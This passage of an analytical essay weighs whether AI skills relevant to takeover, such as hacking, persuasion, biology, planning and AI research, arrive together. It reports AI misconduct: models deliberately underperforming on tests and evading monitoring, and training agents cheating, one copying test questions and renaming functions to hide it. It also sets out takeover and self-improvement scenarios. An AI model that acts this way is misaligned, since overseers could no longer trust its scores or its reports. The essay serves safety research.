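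Irregular's CyScenarioBench compares models from several developers. It requires a multi-stage attack and counts only the attempts that reach the end. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable.

| Model | Developer | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
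| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The zeros count against the idea that any strong general model will also be a strong hacker. Gemini 3 Pro had won tournaments at chess and Werewolf against the other leading models of February 2026, and Meta released Muse Spark a day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But as with the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model can improve gradually and still score zero. Anthropic also credits code and autonomy in particular, and the Google and Meta models may have been weaker at those. So the scores do not show that Anthropic trained its model on attacks.

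Soon after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 became the second model to do so. General progress could explain this, but so could both companies training their models for hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that further gains could follow quickly if hacking skill is a by-product of general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead presents the by-product explanation as AISI's conclusion.

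Anthropic could largely settle the dispute with records it probably already has. It could publish how many of the model's RL tasks rewarded finding or exploiting a security flaw, including puzzles and bug-fixing exercises, and how much compute it used on them. It could also describe the training between the two versions of Mythos Preview that outsiders have tested. The later version, released to selected companies in April, was much stronger at hacking than the earlier one. If Anthropic added no security tasks in between, the by-product explanation would be much more convincing.

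The best evidence would come from training two copies of a smaller model the same way, except that one would get other programming work in place of the security tasks.

### Persuasion

For persuasion, targeted training seems to matter more than general progress. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making a model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual helped less.

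The trained skill still depended on general knowledge. The methods worked by getting models to use more of the information they could recall, most of which they had learned in pretraining. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, which might not be a drawback for an AI trying to manipulate someone.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI passed expert humans on these tasks at roughly the same time as it reached a high level in hacking. But an AI that can win an argument or raise money may still be unable to keep up a deception for months, or to win over people who already suspect its motives.

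### Biology

The AI Security Institute gave its written questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Leading models passed these experts in biology some time ago and now score far higher, and they are catching up fast in chemistry.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. In the group with language models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the other group. This difference of one person, on the trial's main measure, was not significant.

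With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial took place in mid-2025, so it did not test models released in 2026.

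AISI has reported larger benefits for planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This need not conflict with the trial, because someone with a good plan may still lack the practical skill to carry it out. Similarly, web knowledge improved what robots recognised much more than how well they moved.

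The evidence on CB-2, which concerns experts, is mixed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which scientists worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult projects. Of 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2.

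Testers disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest upgrade, is better at biology than earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes and no distinct step up. Sequitur Research found large improvements, as thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. There is no proof of this, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A flat score may therefore hide some progress.

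### Strategic planning

Researchers have measured very little of the strategic planning that a takeover would require. The AI Security Institute describes its cyber ranges as tests of sustained planning, but the simulated networks are not actively defended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well models could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, but this does not show how any of them would compare with a human strategist. TakeOverBench relies on forecasting questions, and the Werewolf tournaments compared models only with one another. None of these tests shows whether a model could pursue a political goal for months against capable people who adapt to its actions.

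### Joint or staggered arrival

OpenAI first applied its High capability level to biology in July 2025, to hacking in February 2026 and to AI self-improvement in November 2026. These dates suggest that models acquire these skills one at a time.

Much of this order may come from how the company defines the levels and how much evidence it requires. A model counts as High in biology if it can help a novice cause severe harm, but it counts as Critical in hacking only if it can attack well-protected systems by itself. A biology standard comparable to the one for hacking would be closer to CB-2, which Anthropic's models still had not met in November 2026. OpenAI also acted early on biology as a precaution. If it had waited for laboratory evidence, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not have justified a High rating for the models of mid-2025, and hacking might have come first.

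Comparing successive models on the same tests avoids this problem, and it still shows skills improving unevenly. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. With the same upgrade, the model crossed the AI self-improvement threshold, but SecureBio found no clear improvement in biology.

But the delays between skills are short. About sixteen months after OpenAI's first precaution in biology, its flagship model had reached the Critical level in hacking and the High level in AI self-improvement, and other research had found AI more persuasive than human experts. A government that needs several years to strengthen its defences would benefit little from these skills arriving at different times. Restricting access to the best models does not add much time, because the AI Security Institute finds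 that models anyone can download are only four to seven months behind in hacking.

The order also depends on how easily people can test each skill. A laboratory trial takes months, whereas hacking can be checked automatically. Automatic checks make hacking easier to train and progress in it easier to detect, so hacking may have stood out early for both reasons.

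## AI research skill as a way to produce other skills

Superhuman skill at AI research might be enough to produce the other skills, because a model could use it to train for them. Even if practising AI research did not itself make a model more persuasive, the model could use what it knew about training to make itself, or a successor, more persuasive.

The mathematician I. J. Good published an early version of the argument in 1965. The chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness* quotes his claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, so his argument starts from a system that already has all the skills. But only its skill at designing machines drives the explosion. Bostrom accordingly listed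 intelligence amplification as a separate superpower, which an AI could use to acquire the others.

The takeoff forecast in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline for this argument, in which an AI surpasses first the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, and finally the best people at every mental task, all within about a year. *Situational Awareness* similarly describes hundreds of millions of AI systems making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is a sceptical reply to *AI 2027*.

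### Five steps to a missing skill

Suppose that a model is excellent at AI research but cannot persuade people who distrust it. To build that skill, it would have to:

1. notice that it fails with distrustful people;
2. obtain records of successful persuasion, or an environment to practise in;
3. obtain a score that rises only when its persuasion improves;
4. train a copy of itself without damaging the copy's other skills;
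5. check that the new skill works on real people.

AI research skill helps most directly with the training step of producing another skill. The other steps also depend on things outside the network, such as people to talk to. Researchers have tested these steps very unevenly and know most about training.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can do post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that turn a pretrained network into a useful assistant. An agent gets ten hours and one high-end processor to raise a small pretrained network's score on one test. It gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the web and choose any method. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different network. The benchmark pairs four networks of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

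In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a 4-billion-parameter network to write short Python functions. Before training, the network scored zero on 20 test problems. Opus then found training data on the web and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first attempt, with about 203,000 examples, ran out of time 38% of the way through. After Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and found a missing file, the network scored 28.7%. A final attempt with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

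Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol and for its own system, in which several copies of GLM-5.2 divide the work. The last column of the table shows the versions that the networks' developers released after post-training.

| Test | No post-training | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
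| GSM8K (simple mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling other software) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **23.2** | **36.2** | **39.0** | **51.1** |

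Opus 4.6 had the best average in March 2026, but much of its gain may have come from teaching the networks to answer in the right format. The same networks average 18.1% without training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer scored well above that.

The average scores understate the remaining gap to human teams in some ways. An agent trains each network for a single test, while the developers' versions have to handle many kinds of tasks. Rank and colleagues do not measure the network's other abilities after the agent trains it, so an agent's network could beat the developers' version at calling software but lose its ability to hold a conversation. On the other hand, the agents had only ten hours of processor time, while developers' teams use thousands.

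The agents could already write Python and solve simple mathematics problems, so they could recognise good training data. A model trying to build a skill it lacks, such as persuading distrustful people, might not know which examples to learn from.

*TrainExplorer* suggests that part of the problem is how agents search. Most choose one method, usually imitation of worked examples, and adjust its details. The paper's system first consults a library of more than 300 research papers to list possible methods, then changes one part of the training at a time to learn what helps. GLM-5.2 averaged 31.7% with ordinary coding software and 39.0% with this system. The improvement therefore relies partly on methods that people had already invented and published.

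Generating data automatically can also help. ANDES, a system that gives an agent a tool for this, reached 33.4% with the model GLM-4.7. In Rank and colleagues' tests, which used different software, GLM-4.7 had not improved on the untrained networks' average. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to learn from. If this works, developers will be able to train agents directly for post-training, as they do for other skills.

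### Cheating on the score

Agents that train a network to score well on a test sometimes raise the score without improving the skill being tested. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the agents' work and found 23 apparent violations by five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test questions into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished version of the network.

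Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average and no violations, so the pattern does not always hold.

An AI that wanted a skill for its own purposes would have less reason to cheat, because a false score would leave it without the skill. But it could still fool itself if it tried a hundred training methods and kept the one with the highest score, since that score might be due to luck.

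*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in research that is hard to check. The results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A model that graded its own political strategies could fail in the same way, because it would be judging them with the skill it lacked.

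### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took more care to make the score reliable. Working with Anthropic, they had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten faults, such as deceiving users, flattering them or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method and shared their results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

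Each agent tried to raise its score on three to five tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 16%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one test from the agents.

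For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model on the secret test. Selected methods also improved models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests was essential, because training against a single test did not produce a general improvement.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the researchers covered. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

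Even with these precautions, the researchers found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data to imitate the tests.

In this study, agents found a method and trained with it largely by themselves, but people had already chosen the faults and the tests. Fixing those faults may also be easier than building a missing skill. A model that flatters its users can usually already disagree with them, so training only has to make it do so more often. But planning a campaign against a hostile government may require something the model never does, however often it tries.

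### Engineering without research judgement

Agents have done much worse when given only a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked it to write its own paper on each. The agent used Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

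The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but graders rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed promising ideas, close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

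The agent noticed that its work was poor. It repeatedly asked other AI systems for reviews, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human graders later found. The agent added caveats to its conclusions but continued in the same direction. This suggests that when an AI system uses research to produce other skills, noticing a weakness may be easier than deciding what to do about it.

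Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but neither they nor *TrainExplorer* tested GPT-6 Astra or its successor. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is still informative, because the same model, Opus 4.8, succeeded when it could raise a score every half hour and failed when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress.

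### What the developers measure

AI companies have tried to measure how much of their own research they have automated, and outsiders cannot check the results. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still set the priorities.

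Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster overall. If it did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is also sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He wrote this in September, before OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High level for AI self-improvement, so his interpretation may not hold for newer models.

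Companies have made other claims that are hard to interpret. In a survey cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider survey gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but merging more code does not necessarily mean making more progress. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers weeks by helping to post-train a smaller model, Luna. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the 81-page system card does not mention this.

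### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI may speed up research without starting an explosion, because improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or training compute:

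return to research × research gain per point × points per improvement > 1

- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Estimates suggest that both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this to 1.
- The research gain per point is how much research effort grows when models gain one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The researchers have almost no direct evidence for this number.
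- Points per improvement is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which means needing 2.7 times less training compute for the same result.

The condition holds if each extra point adds about 15% to research effort, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is close to 1. A 2.7-fold improvement then eventually produces another of the same size.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold increase in the staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. This makes the product about 0.6, so a 2.7-fold improvement leads to a further improvement of only about 1.8-fold, and the gains shrink with each round.

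This is a rough calculation, and its conclusion could easily be wrong. A fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would make the feedback even weaker. But the gain per point seems to be rising. If the entire fourfold increase had come in the last eight of those points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

Forecasters disagree too, partly because they answer different questions. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Neither forecast covers whether the resulting AI systems would be good at persuasion or strategy.

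In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an AI could become rapidly better at AI research while its other skills lagged. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help an AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, mostly in software, games, mathematics and other work that is easy to check.

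They also describe how narrow progress could become broad. An AI that was trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would make almost every missing skill easier to build, because the AI would no longer need a separate large dataset or practice environment for each one. If such a discovery is likely, the case that AI research skill can produce other skills is much stronger.

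### Time that cannot be shortened

If an AI lacks four skills and each takes six months to build at today's pace, building them one after another takes 24 months. If the AI does the work four times as fast, it takes six months.

Now suppose that half the time for each skill is spent on something the AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for a laboratory culture to grow or for people to react to a campaign. Each skill then takes three months of waiting and three-quarters of a month of work, so all four take 15 months, and they would still take 12 if the work were instant.

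Working in parallel would help more than working faster. If the AI could build all four skills at once, it would finish in 3.75 months, but it would need more computing power, which may be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. An AI with many ideas to test would have to compete for the same processors.

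Progress may also come in spurts. If AI is good at only one part of the training process, the other parts soon limit overall progress. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double in speed.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between building a better model and benefiting from it. Developers have to train, test and deploy the model before it can speed up research, and they may lose part of the potential gain in the process. Safety testing lengthens the delay, so developers and governments have some control over how fast the cycle runs.

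### Skills without a fast, honest score

Takeover-relevant skills differ greatly in whether they have a score that a model can raise only by getting better at the skill, and in how quickly that score arrives. The table gives a rough judgement of both for each skill.

| Skill | Best available check | Speed | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whether an attack works on a copy of the target | Minutes to hours | Defenders who notice and respond |
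| AI research | Whether a trained model does better on unseen tests | Hours to weeks | Whether a new line of research is worth pursuing |
| Persuasion | Whether people change their minds or donate money | Minutes to days | Deception that has to last for months |
| Weapons-related biology | Whether laboratory work succeeds | Days to months | Obstacles outside the laboratory |
| Earning money | Profit | Days to months | Whether the method keeps working once others copy it |
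| Strategic planning | Whether a plan succeeds against real opponents | Months to years | Whether the plan or luck was responsible |

Hacking is the easiest of these skills to produce, and a model that was good at AI research could probably develop it quickly, regardless of how Mythos Preview acquired its own. Strategic planning is the hardest. An AI might instead practise on tasks that are easy to check, but RL on such tasks has not reliably improved other skills.

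The AI could also practise against simulated people. This would be fast, but it would learn to beat the simulation. KataGo's opponents found positions that the program misjudged but human amateurs handle easily. A model trained to manipulate simulated voters might likewise discover arguments that work only on simulated voters.

Real people's reactions give a more accurate score, and an AI learning persuasion could test its approaches on many people at once. A model with a million conversations a day could compare thousands of approaches within a week, so it would matter less if each person reacted slowly. Political strategy can't be tested in parallel this way, because an AI cannot run a thousand separate attempts to take over the same government, and each failed attempt would also warn its opponents.
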